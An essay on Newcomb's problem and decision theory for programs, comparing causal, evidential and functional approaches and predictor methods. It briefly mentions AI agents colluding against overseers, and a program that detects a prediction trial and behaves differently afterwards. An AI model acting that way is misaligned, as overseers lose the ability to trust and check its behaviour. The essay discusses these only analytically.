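# Does a Decision Algorithm for Newcomb-Style Problems Need a Theory of Acausal Dependence?

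## The two boxes, the predictor and the question

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000 in plain view, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent and predicted its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nobody can now change what the boxes contain.

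Most of the writing on the puzzle concerns people. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists human participants among the conditions of the standard problem. But a computer program can face the boxes too, and its programmer must write it knowing that a predictor will examine it and set the payoffs according to what the predictor expects the program to do. Must the programmer first work out how a choice can bear on a prediction it did not cause? Such a relation, if it exists, is usually called acausal dependence, meaning that something would differ if the agent's choice differed, although the choice does not cause it. The same question comes up in any Newcomb-style problem, meaning any problem where the payoffs depend on both the agent's choice and a prediction of that choice.

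### Two arguments from the same four payoffs

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated his two arguments in 1974 for the readers of *Scientific American*, in a letter that fills most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The dominance argument compares the rows one column at a time. The million is already either in the box or not. If it is, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The expected-utility argument starts from the predictor's record. Whatever the agent does, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, so a two-boxer should expect $1,000 and a one-boxer the million.

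Nozick also drew the table a second way, with the columns "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". Two-boxing then yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or $0. These are the same four sums, but neither row now beats the other in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Whether it can be used to defend two-boxing therefore depends on which facts one may hold fixed while comparing the acts.

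Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would have taken only the opaque box and 37 would have taken both. Five proposed cheating, and the rest thought that the conditions were impossible or that no such predictor could exist. Many readers proposed using dominance only when the state of the boxes is probabilistically independent of the act. It is not independent here, since most one-boxers find the million and most two-boxers do not.

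Nozick had considered that rule in 1969 and given it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, which a son of his would certainly have inherited. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was, but has no effect on it. So a statistical link between act and state is not enough to justify rejecting dominance. Nozick thought that what matters is whether the act influences the state.

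He cautioned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one that resembles it, because whatever makes the second case unclear may also be a reason to decide it differently. So someone could go to graduate school in the first case and still leave the $1,000 in the second, but they would have to explain how a predictor differs from a gene.

### Two rules and a break-even point

Decision theorists have turned the two arguments into general rules. Under both, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility (here simply the dollars), averages those numbers by probability, and picks the act with the highest average. The rules differ over which probabilities go into the average. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes them compactly, with A for the act and U for the utility:

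Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a).

Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act a with the highest E(U(a)).

E stands for an expected, or average, value. The upright bar in the first line means "given that", so EDT averages over the cases in which the agent does a. In the second line, U(a) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a and left unchanged whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also gives a version of the causal theory that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981. In this version, the value of an act is the sum of P(K) × U(K and the act) over all the hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its act. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so an act gets no credit for being evidence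 of something good that it does not cause.

Neal works both rules through for a predictor that is right with probability R, whichever way the agent chooses. For EDT:

V(one-boxing) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = R × 1,000,000

V(two-boxing) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If R is 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005.

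For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The act cannot change the contents of the box, so the same q goes into both lines:

U(one-boxing) = q × 1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Under CDT, the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than that of taking only the opaque box, whatever the value of q. The predictor's accuracy R does not appear in the calculation, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

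The break-even accuracy is only slightly above the 0.5 that a coin toss would score. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that it is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the large prize is cut from $1,000,000 to $10,000, the predictor still needs to be right only 55% of the time, so the two rules can conflict even when the predictor is mediocre. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks that two-boxing is correct at any such accuracy, but doubts that people would behave that way.

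But the EDT calculation requires R to be the right figure for this agent, given everything the agent knows about itself. Neal gives the example of a game show from the literature, in which the oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. The oracle's general record of 99% is then no use to her in estimating what one-boxing would bring, and EDT favours two-boxing as well. A program that can read its own code may know much more about itself than she does.

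### Two copies of one program

Here, a program is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. A decision algorithm is a program whose input is a description of a situation and whose output is an action. It is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, on any machine and on any day. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a decision to toss a coin can itself be the fixed output of a deterministic procedure. The procedure does not determine how the coin lands, and Nozick's predictor handles this by leaving the box empty for anyone it expects to choose by a random event.

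A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. In the standard problem the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor did, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action. If the second box were made of glass, the agent would see either a million or nothing. It would have two actions available in each case, and so four deterministic policies.

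With determinism in hand, one can drop the predictor altogether. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
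| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Now suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program, run in separate rooms on the same input, which includes the fact that they are copies. Neither run has any causal effect on the other, but barring a hardware fault their outputs must match, so one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. Each copy scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

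A program that follows CDT gets 1. It assigns some probability p to the other copy's cooperating, holds p fixed, and computes 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. Both copies make this calculation, so both defect. Soares and Fallenstein regard the result as a plain mistake, because the calculation gives weight to logically impossible outcomes. Lewis knew the argument but still held that defecting is rational, however alike the players are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each does better by defecting than he would by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists argue that one twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates but does not cause the other to cooperate.

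Lewis did show that the prisoner's dilemma between copies and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Suppose each prisoner decides whether to take a visible $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 alone. Each prisoner then faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. The prediction need not come first, so long as the agent cannot affect it. The most obvious way to predict an agent is to put a replica in the same situation and watch what it does, and the other prisoner can serve as a replica, though some prisoners are better replicas than others. José Luis Bermúdez has since disputed the equivalence, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis's side. For identical programs, at least, the match between replica and agent is about as close as it could be, and there is nothing mysterious about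 how it arises, since anyone can produce it by running the same program on two computers.

### What the theory would have to deliver

Suppose a program f, given the input x, returns the action b. To weigh its options, it has to consider what would happen if it returned c instead. But f is deterministic, so f(x) = b is as fixed as a sum in arithmetic. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes how odd it is to ask what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b. Statements about what would happen in such cases are called logical counterfactuals, and a theory of acausal dependence would have to specify which of them are true. Given a program, a description of the world that contains it, and an output it might return, the theory would specify everything else that would be different if the program returned that output.

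CDT already has a workable method for finding an act's ordinary effects, which is to set the act by intervention and trace what it causes. This method holds the other copy's move and the predictor's forecast fixed. A theory of acausal dependence would let both vary with the act, but it would also have to hold the right things fixed. The gene from Nozick's story is the natural test, because it is correlated with the choice just as the prediction is.

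*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates where the line falls with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, even if their designs differ and neither sends the other a signal. On this view, a good predictor computes something like the agent's decision function, and a gene does not. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. In their functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if it were fixing the function's output wherever something computes it.

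The picture is attractive for exact copies. It helps less with a predictor who works from a page of notes and is right 90% of the time, because one then has to say how much of the forecast would have changed. It is also unclear what else to revise when one supposes that a calculation had a different result. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, would 6288 + 1049 have been 7338? A rule that changes too little leaves the copy's move unchanged, and one that changes too much breaks the arithmetic the program needs to compute its payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of this sort existed.

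### Three jobs that the question runs together

Whether a decision algorithm needs a theory of acausal dependence may well depend on which of several jobs the theory is meant to do.

One job is to write a program that gives the right answer to a single known problem. For Newcomb's problem, the program can consist of one instruction to return "one-box", and it contains no theory. The programmer has to prefer that instruction to the alternative, but a programmer who writes it before the predictor looks causes the prediction in the ordinary way, through the code that the predictor will read. The program can't solve any other problem, such as Nozick's case of the man with two possible fathers.

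Writing a general program that works out its own answer to an unfamiliar problem is much harder. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the difficulty to a shift of viewpoint. A person looking at a decision problem from outside can plug in one agent after another and see which does best, but only after dividing the world into the agent and everything else. Most of the difficulty lies in making that division. A program inside the problem gets a world that already contains it, sometimes in several places, so it has to find the division itself or do without one. Some proposals try to do without it, for instance by having the program learn from past payoffs, or by having it choose a whole policy using the beliefs it held before its observations came in, as in updateless decision theory (UDT).

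Another task is to show that the answer is rational, which can differ from showing that it gets the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. On that view, a program could collect the million every time and still choose irrationally every time. *Two-boxing is irrational* takes the opposite view. It argues that an agent who expects to two-box has no intelligible aim to justify doing so, except getting more than it would if it one-boxed, and that this is not a proper aim. Sjölander objects that people on both sides claim their favourite theory performs better without defining performance. He proposes measuring it by imposing one decision theory on a whole population and looking at the results.

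People disagree about which of these jobs needs a theory of acausal dependence. Soares and Fallenstein want one for the general program, because they think someone who cannot formally state what the best decision is will probably not be ready to build a machine that approximates it. A causal theorist who accepts the split between disposition and act can write the one-line program on causal grounds alone and still call its output irrational. Neal thinks none of the jobs needs the theory, because on his analysis CDT gives the correct answer in every version of the problem once we specify concretely how the predictor makes its predictions.

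## Choosing a program before the predictor examines it

Suppose a designer has to supply the program that will face the two boxes, and the predictor will scan it after she hands it in. The scanner is right 90% of the time, about one-boxing and two-boxing programs alike. The designer cares only about how much money the program brings back. So for every program p she could hand in, she asks what the average payoff would be if she set the program to p, and takes the best:

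choose the program p with the highest E(U(p))

This is CDT's own rule with a program in place of the act. Handing in a program is an act like any other, and it has an effect on what the scanner finds. The sums are short:

E(U(one-boxing program)) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

E(U(two-boxing program)) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

She hands in the one-boxing program, and at no point does she need a theory of acausal dependence.

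EDT gives the same two figures to an agent already standing in front of the boxes, but the 0.9 has a different meaning there. For EDT it is how often the predictor is right about agents who choose this way, while for the designer it is how often the scanner would be right about a program if she put that program in front of it. These can differ. Suppose the predictor never opens the program and only reads the maker's name on the case, because it has noticed that nearly all of one firm's programs one-box and nearly all of another's two-box. It could still be right 90% of the time. But if a designer at the first firm submits a two-boxing program, the name on the case stays the same, so she gains $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. The maker's name plays the same role as the gene in Nozick's story, and ordinary causal reasoning is enough to handle it correctly.

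Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction with two contracts. The first takes effect before the prediction and binds a follower of CDT to one-box. The second binds her not to smoke, in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. She would sign the first at once and refuse the second, because only the first improves her chance of the large prize.

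### The same code before and after copying

Which program the designer should choose depends on when she acts. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program. If she writes the code before it is copied, both players run it. Each gets 2 if the code cooperates and 1 if it defects, so she should write code that cooperates. If she instead alters one player after the copying, the other doesn't change. She should then make the altered player defect, because it gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

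The designer's preferences and the payoffs are the same in both cases. CDT gives both answers, and Soares and Fallenstein accept them. They disagree with CDT about what the program should compute once it is running. By then the copying has already happened, and a program that follows CDT will defect, which the designer did not want when she wrote it.

The copy need not be exact. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that makes the same move 90% of the time. On the same payoffs, where a lone defector gets 3, cooperating earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. They also imagine an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. This is plausible, since the people who write a program are often the best placed to predict it.

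### Setting the rule and setting the act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) formalises the designer's position. A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow, so an intervention on a variable changes only the variables downstream of it. An ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem shows the agent's decision as a single point and doesn't represent the program that produces it.

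A mechanised graph adds one. Every ordinary variable gets a second variable, its mechanism, which settles how the first responds to its inputs. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on the decision and the prediction. The decision rule has an arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to the kind of rule it finds. One can now intervene in two places:

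E(U | do(act = a)): the average payoff if an outsider sets the act to a

E(U | do(rule = r)): the average payoff if an outsider sets the rule to r

Intervening on the agent's act breaks its dependence on the agent's rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we intervene on the rule instead, the act and the prediction change together, and one-boxing earns more. MacDermott and colleagues call the theory that evaluates rules this way, without first updating on the agent's observations, "updateless CDT". In the standard problem, the agent observes nothing relevant to the prediction, so only the switch from acts to rules makes a difference.

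Both quantities can be estimated by experiment. To estimate the first, MacDermott and colleagues would find many similar agents, assign each an act at random in a way the predictor could not have foreseen, and record the payoffs. To estimate the second, an experimenter would randomly assign decision rules instead. Suppose a thousand programs face the 90% scanner. If the experimenter assigns acts at random after the scan, about the same share of opaque boxes is full in both groups, and the two-boxing group averages about $1,000 more. If the experimenter assigns programs at random before the scan, the one-boxing group averages about $900,000 and the two-boxing group about $101,000. Both experiments are sound, but a designer who submits her program before the scan should want the results of the second.

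Updateless CDT one-boxes but still defects against an exact twin, which looks like a problem for her. MacDermott and colleagues trace this to an ambiguity in what it means to set a rule. On a physical reading, it means changing what one agent's source code turned into when it was compiled on one machine. The twin's rule stays the same, and the two rules match only because they have a common cause. On a logical reading, it means changing how that source code compiles in every case, so the twin's rule changes too and the agent cooperates. But the logical reading has a serious weakness. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to find out the effects of such an intervention from observation and experiment.

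A designer who writes the source code before anyone copies it doesn't need a theory of acausal dependence. Her choice of code is a common cause of both players' decision rules, and it affects them through ordinary physical causation. The cooperating code of Soares and Fallenstein therefore doesn't really conflict with the defecting agent of MacDermott and colleagues, because the designer can causally influence both players, while the agent can influence only one.

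### A score for whole theories

Sjölander asks the designer's question about a whole population. He has in mind a policy-maker who could change how people decide, perhaps through education or regulation, and who wants to know which decision theory to promote. He scores each theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if an intervention gave everyone d.

For many problems, Sjölander can prove which theory scores best. He assumes that each theory's followers have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to compare, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and a third theory, which he calls personal decision theory, scores best. It tells each agent to maximise what that agent would get, whereas his version of CDT uses the population average. If smoking suits most people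 but harms a few, CDT recommends smoking to everyone, while personal decision theory recommends it only to those it suits.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. If the predictor can detect an agent's theory, or something the theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity, then the theory changes the contents of the box as well as the act. Sjölander writes x for the small prize, z for the large one, and Δ for the causal effect of the theory on the prediction:

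Δ = (probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone followed CDT) − (the same probability if everyone followed EDT)

Switching the population from EDT to CDT gains each agent x, because it now takes the second box, and costs it Δ × z on average, because the opaque box is empty more often. So CDT outscores EDT exactly when

Δ < x/z

With Nozick's prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the theory entirely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and EDT earns $999,000 more than CDT. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and would make the same forecast whatever theory the agent followed, Δ is 0 and CDT earns $1,000 more. For the 90% scanner, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so one-boxing has an advantage of $799,000, the same gap the designer found.

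The measure Δ doesn't favour either school in advance, because its value depends on the predictor. A forecast that would change in only two cases out of a thousand is enough to favour one-boxing. Δ is also an ordinary causal quantity, which an experiment could measure even though a predictor's past record does not reveal it.

Sjölander's formula also covers programs that randomise. If a program two-boxes with probability p, and q(p) is the chance that the predictor then forecasts two-boxing, the average payoff is x × p + z × (1 − q(p)). The best program never two-boxes if q always rises faster than x/z as p grows, and always two-boxes if q always rises more slowly than that. If q rises faster than x/z over some ranges of p and more slowly over others, a program that randomises can do best. For example, if the predictor fills the box for any program more likely than not to one-box, a program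 that two-boxes 49% of the time collects the million every time, plus an average of $490. Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for anyone who chooses by a random event removes this advantage.

### Whether the money measures rationality

People have long argued for one-boxing by pointing to the payoffs, usually with the taunt "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" As MacDermott and colleagues put it, followers of EDT almost always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires and followers of CDT almost never do.

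Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" in 1978, in one of the papers that founded causal decision theory, and Lewis gave much the same answer in a 1981 article named after the taunt. They argued that if someone good at predicting behaviour pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but this is no criticism of the rational ones. The two-boxer could never have won the million, because the box was already empty when he arrived, and he took all the money there was.

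The reply has some force, because a score from a single problem can be worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This rule is terrible, but its followers would do very well if a predictor paid exactly those agents who followed it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize the point in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. For any decision theory, there is a problem that pays agents simply for using a different one. So no theory can do best in every problem, and it would be unreasonable to demand that.

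Yudkowsky and Soares therefore separate fair problems from unfair ones. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on what agents do, or on what the predictor expects them to do, and unfair if they depend on the procedure agents use to decide. By this standard, the alphabet problem is unfair and Newcomb's problem is fair. In Newcomb's problem, a program that one-boxes after a long evidential calculation gets the same million as a program whose only instruction is to return "one-box", and CDT gets less only because it two-boxes.

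Fairness is harder to guarantee when the predictor works by reading code, because two programs may behave identically while the scanner misreads the more tangled one more often. Sjölander has to rule this out by stipulating that theories which recommend the same act give the same chance of a two-boxing forecast, though he grants that followers of one theory might be more opaque to the predictor than followers of another. Without that assumption, the designer must also consider how easy her program is to read. If the scanner is right 99% of the time about a one-line program and 70% of the time about a tangled one, and both always one-box, the first earns $990,000 on average and the second $700,000, so she should write the first.

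A causalist can agree that the problem is fair, because payoffs follow behaviour, and still hold that the disposition is rational and the act irrational. A commenter on Schmied's blog argues this, comparing it to the dispute in ethics between judging each act by its results and judging acts by the rules that would have the best results. Schmied disagrees, pointing out that defenders of FDT and UDT make a much stranger claim, that the act is correct even though it is locally irrational. He thinks they are right but have not properly explained why. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), suggests a compromise in which the advice is treated as something like "cooperating with your past self" and no longer presented as decision theory.

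The designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree on which program she should submit. But the highest-scoring program isn't always the best one for her. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for keeping AI systems honest have agents police one another, in the hope that they settle into mutual defection. Agents that reliably cooperate with their own kind might instead collude against their overseers. In such a case the designer's payoff differs from the program's, and she should use her own in the formula.

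### A buyer who pays to lose money

The dispute becomes harder to avoid if the designer installs a decision theory and lets the program work out its own acts. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist still has a partial defense of his program, because it gets $1,000 and could not have gotten more given what was in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a follower of CDT could decline to play and lose nothing, but still chooses to lose money.

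A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe her prediction to be right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no coin to toss that she could not foresee. If he buys a box, it contains the $3 only when she was wrong about him:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

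He should keep his money, and EDT tells him to. CDT tells him to buy. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box or the second, and p0 his probability that she expected him to buy neither. These add up to 1. The first box is full if she expected him to buy the second or neither, so the probability that it is full is p0 + p2. For the second box it is p0 + p1. Together the two come to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. CDT holds that probability fixed while the buyer considers buying the box, and values the purchase at

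at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys the box. Once he has paid, he knows what he chose, and he agrees with the seller that it is worth only 75 cents.

The seller doesn't need 75% accuracy. She can make money on average from any CDT buyer whose choices she predicts better than a coin toss would. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes she expects him to leave. At 55% accuracy, she could use $2.10. CDT would then value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box the buyer takes is worth an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents.

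Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several causalist responses. One is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. That may be plausible for some people, but if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Giving the program a random number generator doesn't help if the seller can see whether the buyer uses it and empties both boxes when he does. A buyer who follows CDT then expects that a random purchase would almost certainly lose the dollar, so he chooses without the generator and loses as before.

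Another response is that CDT was not meant to cover this case. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unattractive, because the case closely resembles the problem that is supposed to show CDT at its best. It is also harder to set aside than Newcomb's problem. A causalist may reasonably ignore the possibility of Newcomb's problem because hardly anyone has a motive to give a million dollars to one-boxers, but many people have a motive to take money from a predictable buyer.

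In a second version the loss becomes certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday. Because he follows CDT, he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. Yet he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

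A causalist favours committing to one-boxing before the scan and two-boxing after it. He can justify this change in advice because the scan ended the agent's influence over the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction was made on Sunday. The advice changes between those days only because CDT treats a choice the agent is making now differently from one it will make tomorrow.

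A designer who writes the program before Sunday can easily choose one by causal reasoning. A program that refuses both offers earns $0, one that buys a box on Tuesday loses $0.25 on average, and one that pays on Monday loses $0.20. She therefore hands in the program that refuses. If she hands in a program that runs CDT instead, strangers can profit from it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that orthodox CDT needs substantial changes, but these need not involve acausal dependence. They suggest that the buyer could hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second probably is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. This buyer refuses both boxes but still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The money-losing buyer is therefore good evidence against building a program around plain CDT, but weaker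 evidence that the builder must work out how a choice bears on a prediction it did not cause.

### Where acting early is not enough

The designer's method works because she acts before the scan. Now suppose that last week the predictor examined the designer, forecast which program she would write, and set the box's contents accordingly. Writing the program no longer affects what the box holds, so by causal reasoning she should write the two-boxing one. She is then in the same position as the agent in the original problem, because a good predictor will have forecast that choice.

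Someone who chose earlier might still do better, such as an employer who decided which designer to hire before the predictor arrived. But the predictor may have examined the employer too. Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in agents that can rewrite themselves. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at a given time will do well in Newcomb-style problems that begin afterwards and badly in those that began before. They imagine a blackmailer who already has the agent's original source code, so according to CDT, any repair the agent makes to itself comes too late to matter.

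The other limit is that the designer may not know which problems her program will meet. If she had a list of them, with probabilities, she could use the same formula and choose the program with the highest average over the list. For any problem not on the list, the program must compare its options itself. It also can't do this by asking the designer's question, which is which program is best. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) that an agent cannot change its whole algorithm, so it makes little sense for the agent to evaluate different algorithms. He thinks the agent controls its policy instead.

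Soares and Fallenstein, also writing at MIRI, argue from this that a theory of counterfactuals is needed. They first claim that testing is not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that breeds better and better variants of a design. In simulation it would have produced an oscillating circuit, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A highly capable program may end up in situations its makers did not imagine, so they need to understand why its way of making decisions is a good one.

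That requires saying what a good decision is, and "take the action with the highest expected utility" is incomplete until someone specifies what would have happened if the program had acted differently. CDT's advice about the two copies reverses once the copying is done, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein infer that identifying the best action requires a method for constructing counterfactuals, in addition to preferences and the instruction to maximise expected utility.

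They think the designer cannot leave it to the program to find that method, because a program will evaluate any proposed repair by the method it already has. A program that starts with CDT will therefore keep the faults that cannot be detected using CDT. The designer might instead tell it to work out which decision theory its makers would have wanted if they'd had more time to think. She would then have to trust its judgement on that question, and she may not know enough to do so.

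The argument gives good support for the claim that a general program needs some account of what would happen if it acted otherwise, but less for the claim that this account must include acausal dependence. CDT is also a theory of counterfactuals, though an unfinished one. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it has no method for locating "the agent's action" in a description of the world in terms of transistors, and that it may have trouble when some choices take so much computation that the machine overheats. A designer has reason to go beyond CDT if her program may face problems in which the prediction was made before she could influence it, or problems she failed to foresee. Soares and Fallenstein do not estimate how common such problems are, but they say these can easily arise wherever others know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect it to do. MacDermott and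 colleagues expect AI systems to face them often, since others can copy or inspect a system's code or trained weights.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has given a more modest reason for the institute's interest. He says the current understanding of good reasoning has gaps, including in counterfactuals and coordination, and that the aim is not to make advanced AI systems run a decision theory. Someone who knew no probability theory could use trial and error to build a machine that reasons about probabilities, much as evolution did with human beings. But they could not tell in advance which designs were promising, or trace a fault to its cause. Soares has compared this to building a rocket, where knowing the law of gravity helps a great deal even though very little of the work looks like physics.

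A machine-learning researcher in that discussion said that UDT had little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, two game-playing programs, and thought the same would probably be true of the first powerful AI systems. Others answered that probability theory, game theory and CDT itself had greatly helped people build such programs. The researcher worried mainly that powerful systems, built out of messy deep learning, would probably arrive before anyone had a comparable theory of counterfactuals to offer their builders. But the researcher found it plausible, though far from certain, that aligning much more powerful systems would require the deeper understanding such a theory would provide.

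Another participant wanted to drop talk of decisions altogether in these cases. When other agents respond to the algorithm someone has adopted, one can describe which algorithms do better in which situations. The participant thought this was strictly preferable for a computer program. This is the same calculation the designer makes, and it works as long as she knows the situation, including what the predictor would forecast for each program she might submit.

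## How the predictor examines the program

A predictor's forecast for a program depends on how the predictor examines it. The predictor might look up how similar agents have behaved, run the program, prove a theorem about its code, or work from partial knowledge of it. These methods require different things of the program, and they don't all give it the same reasons for one-boxing.

### What each method demands

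A statistical predictor sorts agents into categories and checks how often past agents in each category took one box. The program can be fast or slow, deterministic or random, because the predictor never looks at how the program computes. The predictor needs only some observable features and a supply of comparable agents.

Neal shows how such a predictor could be equally accurate about both choices. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% would. A predictor that always forecasts the more common choice in each person's category is right about 89% of the two-boxers but only 73% of the one-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one, it is right about 77% of each group. Collecting the data is harder, because people's answers to hypothetical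 questions don't reliably predict what they would do with a million dollars at stake. Neal's predictor therefore tricks its test subjects into believing that an accurate predictor already exists.

If the predictor runs the program, the program must halt in time for the predictor to fill the box. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, so the predictor needs a deadline and a rule for programs that miss it. If the rule is to leave the box empty, a one-boxing program that runs too slowly gets nothing. The program must also receive the same input in the trial as it does in front of the real boxes. If it can recognize the trial from the date, it can one-box in the trial, two-box afterwards and collect $1,001,000.

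Finally, the program has to be deterministic, or the predictor must have the same random bits that the program will use. Neal notes that an AI on an ordinary digital computer, sealed off from the outside world, would meet these conditions. A predictor could copy it, run the copy on a faster machine and get a perfect forecast. A person is much harder to copy, because quantum physics rules out duplicating a quantum state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether coarser measurements of a brain would be enough.

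A predictor can avoid running a program by proving what it will return. Suppose a program counts to a trillion, ignores the result and returns "one-box". Running it takes at least a trillion steps, but a proof that it one-boxes takes a few lines. Every deterministic program that halts has a proof of its output, because a step-by-step record of its run counts as a proof. But that record is as long as the run, so a predictor with limited time can only predict programs that have a shorter proof. If it leaves the opaque box empty whenever it finds no proof in time, a program that one-boxes for reasons too complicated to verify in time will get nothing.

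The predictor probably most often has only partial knowledge of the program. It may have an old version of the code, or the current code without the data the program will read. It can then forecast well only if the part it knows nearly determines the choice. Suppose a program one-boxes unless a file the predictor cannot see contains a certain entry, which happens one time in ten. The predictor's best forecast is one-boxing, which is right 90% of the time. The predictor cannot distinguish this program from one that two-boxes at random 10% of the time, so the same questions arise for both.

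### Programs that randomise

Let p be the chance that a program takes only the opaque box, and suppose the predictor can find out p but not how the program's coin will land. The average payoff is

1,000,000 × (chance that the box is full) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The best p depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box.

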